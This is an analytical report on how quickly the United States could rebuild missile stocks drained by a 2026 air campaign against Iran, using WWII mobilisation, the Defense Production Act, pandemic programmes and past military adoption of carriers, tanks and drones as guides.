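The 39-day air campaign against Iran used a third or more of the American stock of several important missiles. The table combines figures from three CSIS analyses, with the Patriot, THAAD and PrSM figures as reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary. JASSM is an air-launched cruise missile, and the SM-3 and SM-6 are naval interceptors. The recovery dates are from May 2026.

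| Missile | Fired in the 39 days | Share of the pre-war stock | Back to the pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 | About a third | Late 2030 |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 53–81% | End of 2029 |
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | After May 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Not given | About a third | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | More than 1,100 | About a third | Within about a year |
| PrSM | Not given | About 45% | Within months |

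Noury (2026), in *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, gives 2030 or 2031 for the slowest stocks.

The real inventories are secret, so *Last Rounds?*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS, estimates them from public budget documents. It adds up deliveries since 2005, assuming a missile lasts 20 years. It then subtracts 5% for training and tests, followed by the missiles that US forces had fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine. Its estimates for the Iran war combine Pentagon statements with data from Gulf states and past patterns of use. The Tomahawk and JASSM figures come from officials who spoke to newspapers.

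*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Cancian and Park, projects when each yearly order will arrive. It counts stocks as recovered once total deliveries match the number of missiles fired. For the JASSMs in the 2027 budget, it allows six months from the start of the fiscal year to the contract, 36 months from the contract to the first missile, and 11 more to the last. The fiscal year began in October 2026, so the first of these missiles should arrive around April 2030 and the last around March 2031. Signing the contract sooner could save at most six of those 53 months.

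US forces fired similar numbers of JASSMs and Tomahawks, and both missiles have long lead times, but the JASSM stock should recover more than three years sooner. The Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so many were already on order when the war began. Tomahawk orders averaged 86 a year, and at that rate it would take almost 12 years to replace 1,000 missiles. Steady buying keeps deliveries coming, even though each missile still takes just as long to arrive after it is ordered.

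Cancian and Park's dates could slip. They assume that Congress will fund the missiles in the 2027 budget request, and US forces have kept firing since May. By late July, a think tank estimated that Patriot stocks had fallen by about 65%, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). CSIS's November update puts the drop at about two-thirds, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

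The government can also get missiles sooner by making its allies wait longer. In April, Cancian and Park expected no new THAAD interceptors for American forces until 2027. A month later, newer documents showed deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon had moved its own orders ahead of other countries'.

Restoring stocks to pre-war levels would still leave the Pentagon short, because planners already considered those levels too low for a war with China. The Army wants 13,773 PAC-3 MSEs in all. Building that many at 2,000 a year would take almost seven years, even if none went to allies, who now receive about half of the output.

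### From a framework agreement to a missile

In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed to raise output of the PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Lockheed also plans to raise THAAD production from 96 interceptors a year to 400, and RTX plans to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year, up from fewer than 200. To meet the Patriot target, output must grow about 26% a year from 2025, almost the same rate at which American shell output grew after 2022.

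The THAAD plan would make a larger difference. The American Enterprise Institute calculated that reaching the number of interceptors the Pentagon wants would take 27 years at 96 a year. At 400 a year, it would take about six and a half years.

These plans began as framework agreements, in which the Pentagon says how many missiles it intends to buy over up to seven years and the company agrees to expand production. The agreements give a company's board some reason to pay for new machinery, but they commit no public money. Jerry McGinn of CSIS calls such a deal "a best faith effort" in Defense One's *There’s no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*. Congress still has to approve the funds, the Pentagon has to sign a contract, and the company has to deliver.

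By August 2026, several of the agreements had led to contracts. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* lists up to $35 billion for THAAD in June, up to $58.6 billion for the PAC-3 MSE in July and $22.9 billion for the Tomahawk in August. The THAAD contract and most of the PAC-3 MSE contract are "undefinitized", so work can start before the two sides settle the price. Publicly traded companies with framework agreements also reported 31% more capital spending in the second quarter than a year earlier, though some of that went to their civilian businesses.

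Funding for 2,936 of the 3,203 PAC-3 MSE missiles in the 2027 request depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass. The Pentagon also gave companies 21 days to send in plans for faster production, but their estimates of how fast they can go remain private, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*.

### Four missiles after 2022

Loidolt, a researcher at the National Defense University, compared four Army missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine: the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile; the Javelin, an anti-tank missile; GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket; and the PAC-3 MSE.

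| Missile | Purchases before the 2022 invasion | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No American purchases for 18 years | Replacements not due until mid-2026 at the earliest |
| Javelin | Barely enough to keep the line going | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | More than 26,000, including foreign orders, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | More than 1,000, 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

The Pentagon ordered new Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, so slow contracting did not cause the differences. Some parts of the seeker were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Shortages of motors, labour and test equipment held back Javelin production.

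The managers of the other two programmes, GMLRS and PAC-3, had dealt with many such problems before the war. The GMLRS team had bought a lifetime supply of a critical chip and begun to bring in a second motor maker. Lockheed began enlarging its PAC-3 plant in 2019 and finished in late 2022, just as demand jumped. The missile's complexity mattered less than one might expect, since the PAC-3 MSE is far more advanced than the Javelin.

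Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, and the investment that came with them, explain most of the variation among the four missiles. That is a small sample, and he did not choose it at random. The Army may also have bought more of the missiles whose production was already in good shape, which would exaggerate the effect of early orders. Still, the Stinger is direct evidence that when orders stop, parts become unavailable and workers retire.

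A Pentagon exercise in 1982 had already found that a six-month surge would hardly raise output, because production depended on specialised equipment, slow-to-make parts and single suppliers. Six months is about the length of the present AI lead. A new missile designed by AI could start in a worse position than the Stinger, with no earlier orders on the way and no experienced workforce. Its designers could avoid some of these problems by using parts already in mass production.

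### What cheaper missiles give up

Several new cruise missiles follow that approach. The Pentagon signed a framework agreement in May 2026 for Anduril's ground-launched Barracuda-500M and expects the first 1,000 in 2027, according to CSIS. That wait is well under the 34 months a Tomahawk takes from contract to first delivery. The Air Force wants more than 27,000 cheap air-launched cruise missiles over five years, with 1,000 in the 2027 request and more than 5,000 due in 2028. An air-launched missile can fly on a small jet engine and needs no solid rocket motor.

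These delivery plans come from companies and officials, and the new firms have not yet shown that they can build at this scale. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told Defense One that it "remains to be seen" whether the cheap missiles will arrive in large numbers before the reordered expensive ones.

Cheaper weapons usually have less range, a smaller warhead or worse accuracy. The LUCAS attack drone flies about 500 miles, half as far as a Tomahawk, and carries a 40-pound warhead. CSIS put the drone's price at $35,000 in April and $55,000 in August. A JASSM costs $2.6 million and carries a 1,000-pound warhead. At the higher price, 25 LUCAS drones would deliver the same warhead weight for about $1.4 million, but 25 small explosions cannot destroy a deep bunker.

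Guided bombs involve the same trade-off. The United States has about 140,000 JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into precise ones for $66,000 each. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the alternatives to the scarce long-range missiles have ranges under 300 miles, so aircraft have to fly closer to enemy air defences. Tom Karako of CSIS told Defense One that commanders kept firing Tomahawks at Iran because they would not accept that risk. If he is right, cheap short-range missiles won't do much to ease the Tomahawk shortage either.

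Cheap interceptors for ballistic missiles are further from delivery than the standard ones. The Army has bought 13,000 Merops drones, at less than $10,000 each, but they are meant to bring down attack drones. For harder targets, Lockheed has proposed the PAC-3 ACE, which should cost less than half as much as the PAC-3 MSE. It has a shorter range and explodes near its target instead of hitting it. Its first flight is due in early 2028, and production is due to start 18 months later. The standard interceptors in the 2027 budget are due to start arriving before then, in May 2029.

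### Too few orders or too few suppliers?

Karako calls the customer "the root cause" of the shortage. After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* adds that missiles lose out in the yearly budget to ships and aircraft, which serve visibly for 30 years while missiles sit in a bunker. In the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*, Pentagon officials accept part of the blame, saying that short-term contracts left companies unsure of future orders.

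The rival view is that money now arrives faster than industry can use it. In the November 2026 podcast *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America’s Munitions Ramp*, Andersen, Daniels and colleagues discuss why record demand may not lead to deliveries. Many of the small suppliers that big contractors depend on have disappeared over the past two decades. The guests also debate whether China could halt American production by withholding critical minerals. Two of the three guests are industry executives, who may have an interest in stressing how much help suppliers need, but the single seeker plant and the handful of motor makers support their case.

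The two explanations are compatible. Unsteady demand over 30 years better explains how the shortage arose, as the contrast between the JASSM and the Tomahawk shows. The shortage will last mainly because of limits on physical supply, since a new order can't bring back a closed supplier or a retired workforce. Cancian and Park likewise say the immediate problem is time, not money.

Boeing's seeker plant will be an early test of the Patriot plan. In April 2026 the Pentagon signed a framework agreement to triple the plant's output. If PAC-3 MSE production grows at a steady rate towards 2,000 in 2030, Lockheed will need about 1,250 seekers in 2028, nearly twice as many as Boeing delivered in 2025.

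## How much time can emergency powers save?

Emergency powers can save months, and occasionally years, of waiting for money, permits and scarce materials. They save much less of the time needed to make tools, train workers and get a new production line running properly. Even in the Second World War, with generous funding and government control of raw materials, Ford needed about three years to bring its new bomber plant to full output.

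### How the United States ran its war economy

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, a month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and put Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, in charge. The Board could requisition property, decide who received raw materials and force any manufacturer to accept war orders (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

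The Board could also stop civilian production, so companies could not keep making profitable cars instead of tanks. The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February 1942, and in February and May Nelson halted more than 400 other products that used iron and steel. Car makers had used 80% of the country's rubber and employed more than 500,000 people. During the war they made over half of all American aircraft engines and about 80% of tanks and tank parts.

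In March 1942 Nelson told officials to negotiate contracts directly instead of inviting competing bids. Gropman says this saved an enormous amount of time, but the haste was also wasteful. Officials had locomotive plants make tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and they paid for new factories that had no chance of getting enough raw materials.

Many companies also feared that new factories would stand idle after the war, as some had after the First World War. The Defense Plant Corporation, which the government set up in August 1940, took on that risk. It paid for and owned each factory. The manufacturer usually designed the factory, ran it under a lease and had an option to buy it later. By 1945 the corporation had financed about 2,300 projects, including nearly all the country's synthetic rubber plants, at a cost of at least $7 billion.

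### The Controlled Materials Plan

At first, officials allocated scarce materials by giving each contract a priority rating, with A-1 at the top. Officials didn't want to be blamed for late projects, so they rated nearly everything A-1, and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. The government then split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ones. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) says a top rating had become a mere "hunting license" for materials, meaning that it let contractors look for them but didn't guarantee they would get any.

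The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this scramble with rationing of steel, copper and aluminium. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal one unit of each product needed. Subcontractors passed their lists to main contractors, who passed them to the Army, the Navy and other "claimant agencies", which sent their totals to the Board. There were seven agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by that August. The Board compared the totals with the expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their contractors, who shared them with subcontractors. Each share came with a number that worked as a ration ticket at the mill. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison.

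In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected the mills to make about 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.9 million, which was 14% less than the agencies wanted and 10% more than the expected supply. It may have promised too much on purpose, to keep the mills working as hard as they could.

### Bombers, cargo ships and rubber

Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in April 1941. The plant was to make the B-24, a bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had already designed and was building in San Diego. Ford finished its first complete B-24 17 months later, in September 1942, and had built only 56 by the end of that year. Production peaked at more than 400 bombers a month in the spring of 1944, about three years after construction began.

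Tooling, design changes and a shortage of workers delayed Ford more than money did. Consolidated's skilled workers could adjust parts by hand, but Ford's method needed identical parts, so its engineers had to redraw much of the aircraft and make thousands of dies and fixtures. The Army kept changing the design, which made some of the new tooling useless. Workers were hard to find and keep because the plant stood in farmland with little housing, and petrol and tyre rationing made the drive from Detroit harder. AI could have sped up the drawings and die design, but Ford would still have had to cut the dies and house the workers.

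Shipyards improved faster. The first Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, took 244 days from keel-laying in April 1941 to delivery in December. By 1943 the typical time was about six weeks. Yards saved time by welding large sections on the ground, lifting them into place with cranes, and teaching recruits a single task instead of a whole trade. In November 1942 a California yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but this was a publicity stunt that relied on sections prepared in advance.

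Faster work also let each building berth launch more ships. A berth can launch about two ships a year if each hull occupies it for 150 days, as the first one did, and twelve if each hull takes 30 days. But part of the improvement came from new cranes and other equipment, which the economist Peter Thompson later found accounted for much of what earlier studies had credited to learning. Quality also suffered, and a few ships broke in two.

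The choice of design also saved time. The Liberty ship used an old type of steam engine because the Navy needed nearly all the available turbines. The old engine made the ship slow, at about 11 knots, but many more factories could build it than could build turbines.

Rubber was the most urgent of the three programmes, because Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural supply. German chemists had already worked out the basic process for making synthetic rubber, and in the spring of 1941 the government had signed up four tyre companies to run small plants. In December 1941 the American companies agreed to share their patents and technical knowledge. The first bale came out in April 1942, and output passed 700,000 tons in 1944, roughly the country's annual rubber use before the war.

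The rubber plants competed for valves and other equipment with refineries making aviation fuel and yards building escort ships. Officials could give the rubber plants priority, but only by delaying the refineries or the ships. They could also make the existing rubber last longer. According to *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, a chapter of an official history, the government decided in September 1942 to ration petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres.

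### When did mobilisation begin?

American munitions output peaked in late 1943, about two years after Pearl Harbor, but the expansion had started well before the attack. British and French orders had already paid for extra capacity at American aircraft and engine makers. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year and set up a commission to speed up munitions contracts, and in July Congress approved a very large expansion of the Navy. Counting from May 1940, output took about three and a half years to peak.

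The longer figure is the better guide for a country that starts expanding its industry only when it gains an AI lead. It is probably a little pessimistic, because before Pearl Harbor companies were reluctant to give up a booming civilian market and Roosevelt had less political support for harsh measures. But even after the attack, industry fell short of his goals, building about 48,000 of the 60,000 aircraft he asked for in 1942 and about 86,000 of the 125,000 he asked for in 1943.

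Historians disagree about how much government planning contributed. Eliot Janeway, who wrote the most influential account, claimed that the Controlled Materials Plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and munitions output did grow 1.78-fold between 1942 and 1943. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the Plan began as a trial only in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly output was already at 86% of its wartime peak.

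Landon-Lane and Rockoff also used statistical tests to find the months in which the growth of each type of munitions changed most. In most cases growth sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in February 1943, two months before the Plan's trial began. They think output rose mainly because factories that the government and industry had started building earlier were now finished. They compare the mobilisation to the gold rush of 1849, with companies hurrying in to earn large profits.

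Gropman views the Plan more favorably and considers it clearly better than the priority ratings. Another historian, Paul Koistinen, calls it important, but only as one part of a larger system. The tests cannot settle how much the Plan helped, because it could have prevented a slump without causing a jump in the figures. Still, in the third quarter of 1943 the claimant agencies did not pass on about 7% of the carbon steel the Board had allotted them, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce.

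This argument applies only to the Plan. The Board's order to stop making cars came within weeks of the jump in growth in January 1942, and it freed factories that already had machines and experienced workers. Converting them probably helped far more than rationing metals a year later.

### The Defense Production Act

The main American emergency law for industry today is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. It is weaker than the wartime system because Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labour disputes expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

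The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three sets of powers that remain. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and commitments to buy a factory's future output. Title VII lets competing firms make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from competition law. Companies could use such an agreement to share production methods, as the tyre makers did in 1941.

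Officials seem to have learned from the wartime inflation of priority ratings. Rated orders now come in only two grades, DO and DX, and the government reserves DX, the higher grade, for a few programmes. But the Pentagon already places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so most of its weapons contracts have a rating in peacetime. In a crisis, a higher rating helps only if the supplier has less important work to postpone, so it would do little for a factory that makes only urgent missile parts.

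The Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. The U.S. Congress had already passed two short extensions before it used a stopgap spending law to move the expiry date from 30 September. The section on voluntary agreements does not expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole of the Gulf War.

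A bill to renew the Act until September 2031 passed its House committee in April 2026 by 41 votes to none, but by August it had no Senate counterpart. It would let the president use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. To use them to turn an AI lead into weapons before a war, the government would first have to declare an emergency, though presidents do so often. The bill would also let the government spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for one industrial shortage without an act of Congress, which could save more time than any change to priority orders.

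Recent uses of the Defense Production Act have had little to do with speeding up weapons production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent much of a $1 billion fund on energy. The administration set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

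Military use of the Act may soon grow. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for it, more than twice what Congress has provided since 2020. Of this, $6.8 billion would go to critical chemicals and $5.6 billion to missile and munitions production. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, judges that the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but had mixed results in strengthening the defence industry for the long term.

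### Two tests during the pandemic

In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. GM had already begun work with a small manufacturer, Ventec, and was refitting an electronics plant in Indiana. The government signed a contract for 30,000 ventilators on 8 April. GM shipped the first ones that month and the last by the end of August, less than five months after the contract. Much of the speed came from having a finished design and a plant full of workers used to assembling electronics.

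Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, is a better test of how much time emergency powers can save on a new product. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the government launched the programme in May. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after the sequence was published, whereas vaccines usually take years. Federal money let companies build up production while the trials were still running, so that a successful vaccine would not be delayed by a lack of manufacturing capacity. Taxpayers would lose money if a trial failed. The government also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether they worked.

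Production remained slow even with this help. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Priority orders also delayed other medicines. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of its drug for thyroid eye disease because the contractor that filled its vials had to make room for Covid vaccines.

The table compares the five cases. The starting points differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

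| Programme | Starting point | Time to first product | Time to high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | Groundbreaking, April 1941 | 17 months | About 3 years |
| Liberty ships | First keel, April 1941 | 8 months | About 2 years |
| Synthetic rubber | First contracts, spring 1941 | About 1 year | About 3 years |
| GM ventilators | Contract, April 2020 | Under 1 month | Under 5 months, for the whole order |
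| First Covid vaccine | Genetic sequence, January 2020 | 11 months, to authorisation | More than a year |

The ventilators were the simplest conversion, while Willow Run needed a new building, new tooling and a largely new workforce. A missile designed by AI would probably be closer to Willow Run, unless its designers chose parts that existing factories could make. The large vaccine trials produced clear results within months because each had tens of thousands of volunteers and the virus was spreading quickly. Few weapons have that advantage.

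### Which delays can a government remove?

Permits are the clearest example of where emergency powers can save time. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days, instead of taking up to several years. That autumn Denmark's government went further and moved to set aside more than 20 laws and regulations so that a Ukrainian company could build a rocket fuel plant. Both measures save time mostly before construction starts. A faster permit would have done little to shorten the three years Rheinmetall planned between groundbreaking and full output at its Unterlüß shell plant.

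U.S. emergency funding does not automatically remove legal obstacles either. The New York pipeline that received $42 million had been stalled for years, and state officials opposed it.

Governments can also help manufacturers get finance sooner and worry less about losing demand. The Pentagon's framework agreements offer missile makers the prospect of steadier orders, and the department has announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket motor business. According to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, the bill includes $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts on nine munitions, including the Patriot interceptor and the Tomahawk. The bill would also move money that the administration had requested as a one-off into the regular defence budget, which suppliers can rely on more.

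Law can cause delays too. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the Pentagon may not use funds from the present stopgap to start new programmes, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates, unless the law makes an exception. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely next step is another stopgap, and that the White House has suggested one lasting until 31 March. If Congress agreed and kept the same restrictions, they would cover the first six months of the fiscal year, which is about as long as America's whole AI lead.

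Physical delays are much harder to remove. The Pentagon announced in November 2025 that it would put industry on a "wartime footing", and it has since signed long contracts and simplified its buying rules. Yet CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* finds that important munitions still take 25 to 51 months to manufacture. Part of that time is spent waiting in a queue, and a priority order can shorten one customer's wait by lengthening another's.

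Neither money nor legal authority could have stopped the Texas shell plant's machines from cracking the newer steel as they shaped it. Money can pay for skilled workers' training and higher wages, but a new welder or toolmaker still needs months or years of practice. The Liberty yards got round this delay by dividing skilled jobs into simple ones, which works better for cargo ships than for missile seekers.

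### Would AI planners make these powers more effective?

The investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt produced the Controlled Materials Plan six weeks after he took charge of planning at the Board, according to TIME. The Plan took another eight months to come fully into force. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the Plan dealt almost entirely with staffing, because few people with the right experience were willing to move to Washington.

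AI could collect the lists of materials, check them for errors and recalculate the allotments every day instead of every quarter. That might have saved most of the eight months, and a plan in place by 1942, when shortages were worse, might have raised output more than the actual plan did. AI could also have warned officials against building factories that would never get enough materials.

However, finding the right answer was often easier than getting people to accept it. The economist Simon Kuznets warned in March 1942 that the planned programmes exceeded what the economy could produce, but the armed services resisted large cuts until the autumn. Agencies also exaggerated their needs because they expected the Board to cut them. AI could catch some of this by comparing each request with past use, but someone would still need the authority to refuse senior officers. The Navy, for example,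 insisted on aluminium for ship furniture when aircraft makers needed the metal.

A planner also needs to know what factories can make. A month after Pearl Harbor, the head of the government's production office was still asking car makers whether they could make machine guns and, if not, whether they knew anyone who could. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to answer such questions. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers about how much it costs and how long it takes to approve 3D-printed parts, according to Newsroom America. With answers like these, AI could find spare machines, spot a part with only one supplier and suggest a design that doesn't need that part.

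AI would probably save the most time by preparing orders for the items that take longest, such as the Army's delayed TNT plant, so that they are ready to sign on the first day of an emergency.

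## How long do armed forces take to learn to use new weapons?

A Ukrainian drone pilot needs about three months of training to be of much use at the front. Reorganising a whole force around a new kind of weapon takes far longer. The US Navy needed about 20 years to learn to fight with groups of aircraft carriers, although it made the last changes within 18 months of entering the Second World War. AI could shorten the training, because engineers can copy a trained program onto thousands of drones. Commanders would still have to decide who controls the drones, who supplies them and which older weapons to give up.

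### Why equipment is not enough

Suppose an infantry battalion receives 500 attack drones. It needs pilots, and every rifleman who becomes a pilot leaves a gap in a platoon. Somebody has to charge the batteries, repair damaged drones and assign radio frequencies so that the battalion's own jammers don't bring down its drones. Artillery crews need to know when drones are in their line of fire. If the commander doesn't settle these matters, the battalion may fight worse than it did without the drones.

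The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment, matters more than the weapons themselves. He writes that successful armies since 1918 have spread out, used cover, moved in small groups under covering fire and kept reserves well behind the front.

Biddle tests this on battles whose results the balance of weapons cannot explain. In March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines after years of deadlock, with much the same weapons as before but better methods of attack. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with several times as many tanks as the Germans and control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them. Biddle also simulates a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War on a computer. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts.

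These conventional land battles predate cheap drones, so the particular tactics may be out of date. Biddle also concludes from the simulation that American technology was so deadly in 1991 because the Iraqis made mistakes, so a country with an AI lead should gain most from better weapons when its enemy is badly trained.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked at the Pentagon, sets out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that whether a force adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money the change takes and how much the organisation must alter. He compares aircraft carriers, battleship fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Basque group ETA, never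 adopted it. They may have feared losing public support, so this case is weaker evidence about organisation than the carriers are.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, for example, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through more industries. Most of this evidence concerns economic growth, but Ding and Allan Dafoe have also studied electricity's effects on armed forces. Those effects were broad but took decades to appear.

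If Ding is right, a fast adopter can overtake an inventor. Suppose one country gets a new AI capability six months before its rival but takes five years to spread it through its forces, while the rival takes three. The rival finishes 18 months sooner.

### Carriers and tanks between the wars

The dates below run from the first working device to its first decisive use.

| Step | Aircraft carriers | Armoured forces |
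|---|---|---|
| First device | First take-off from a ship, United States, November 1910 | First tanks in battle, Britain, September 1916 |
| First experimental unit in peacetime | USS *Langley*, the first American carrier, March 1922 | Britain's Experimental Mechanised Force, 1927 |
| The winning force takes shape | Japan's First Air Fleet, April 1941 | Germany's first panzer divisions, October 1935 |
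| Decisive use | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Invasion of France, May 1940 |
| Total | 31 years | Almost 24 years |

Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in September 1918, three and a half years ahead of the United States. That lead was about seven times as long as the present AI lead. Britain lost it partly because the Royal Air Force controlled naval flying from 1918 to 1939, which left the Royal Navy with few senior officers who had flown.

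The US Navy kept its own aviators and tried out carrier tactics before it had many carriers. Officers at the Naval War College played war games with imaginary ships and found that a fleet gained most by launching many aircraft at once. Joseph Reeves, who had attended the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. He made the crew of the carrier *Langley* practise until the ship could operate 42 aircraft instead of 14. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a successful mock raid on the Panama Canal. Yet most admirals saw carriers as support for battleships until Japan put the Pacific Fleet's battleships out of action in December 1941. The fleet issued its common doctrine for groups of carriers 18 months later, in June 1943.

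Germany started late with tanks because the peace treaty of 1919 banned it from having any. It tested some secretly in the Soviet Union from 1929 to 1933. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many had thicker armour and bigger guns. The Germans won by massing their tanks in divisions that had their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and by fitting nearly every tank with a radio. They had also learned from invading Poland in September 1939, and within eight months had turned four weaker "light" divisions into panzer divisions.

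The totals of 24 and 31 years overstate how long learning takes, because the first tanks moved at walking pace and often broke down, and money was short after 1918. The later steps are a better guide for a force that already has working equipment and some experience. They took from eight months for the German light divisions to about four and a half years for the panzer force as a whole. All of these periods are longer than the present AI lead.

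### Eight barriers in the US military

In a Carnegie study of August 2026, Steckler examines what slows the American armed forces' adoption of AI, with autonomous drones as his main case. He draws on his service in Army aviation and interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's forces, the drone industry and universities. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and judges how each would change in a total war against an equally strong enemy.

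| Barrier | An example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 a senior Army aviation general argued against buying more drones | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Five decades of reforms to weapons buying brought only minor improvements | Speed up |
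| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries | Output rises, but some parts stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | The military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed | Speeds up, above a minimum of safety |
| Integration | Friendly drones and jammers interfere with one another | Remains complex |
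| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

The study is more useful for identifying barriers than for estimating how long they last, because Steckler doesn't estimate how many months each one adds and he chose examples that illustrate delay. One example is the Army's fitness test, which needs no factory or new technology. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013 and settled on the present version twelve years later, in June 2025.

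His most detailed case is the pairing of Apache attack helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, a special task force used the two together. Its brigade commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force kept changing its equipment and methods, and chose aircraft to suit each mission.

From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, as a stopgap replacement for its old OH-58 scout helicopters. The Shadow took much longer to launch than an Apache and could not fly in winds and rain that the helicopter could handle. Apache crews were already too busy to manage a second aircraft. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but commanders had little reason to report that the scheme was failing. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment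 to the pairing. The Army abandoned the pairing in 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units saw the drone as a "valued asset" for reconnaissance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". A better drone would have solved many of the technical problems, but not the Army's failure to hear bad news, which kept the scheme going for years after crews had stopped believing in it.

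Steckler bases his view that war lowers barriers partly on Ukraine, where senior leaders dismissed cheap FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too crude until front-line units began to lose ground without them. His counterexamples are Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine, and delays in sending mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of deaths. But neither war threatened America's survival, so they are a better guide to limited wars than to a total one.

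### Training the people

Training time depends mostly on how complicated and expensive the aircraft is. The times below come from Steckler, except the one for American fighter pilots, which is the usual length of their training.

| Training | Time |
|---|---|
| US Marine Corps small-drone courses | 2 to 15 days |
| US Army course on small attack drones | 3 weeks |
| Ukrainian FPV pilot, until minimally effective | About 3 months |
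| US Army operator of a larger drone | At least a year |
| US fighter pilot, until joining a first squadron | About 2 years |

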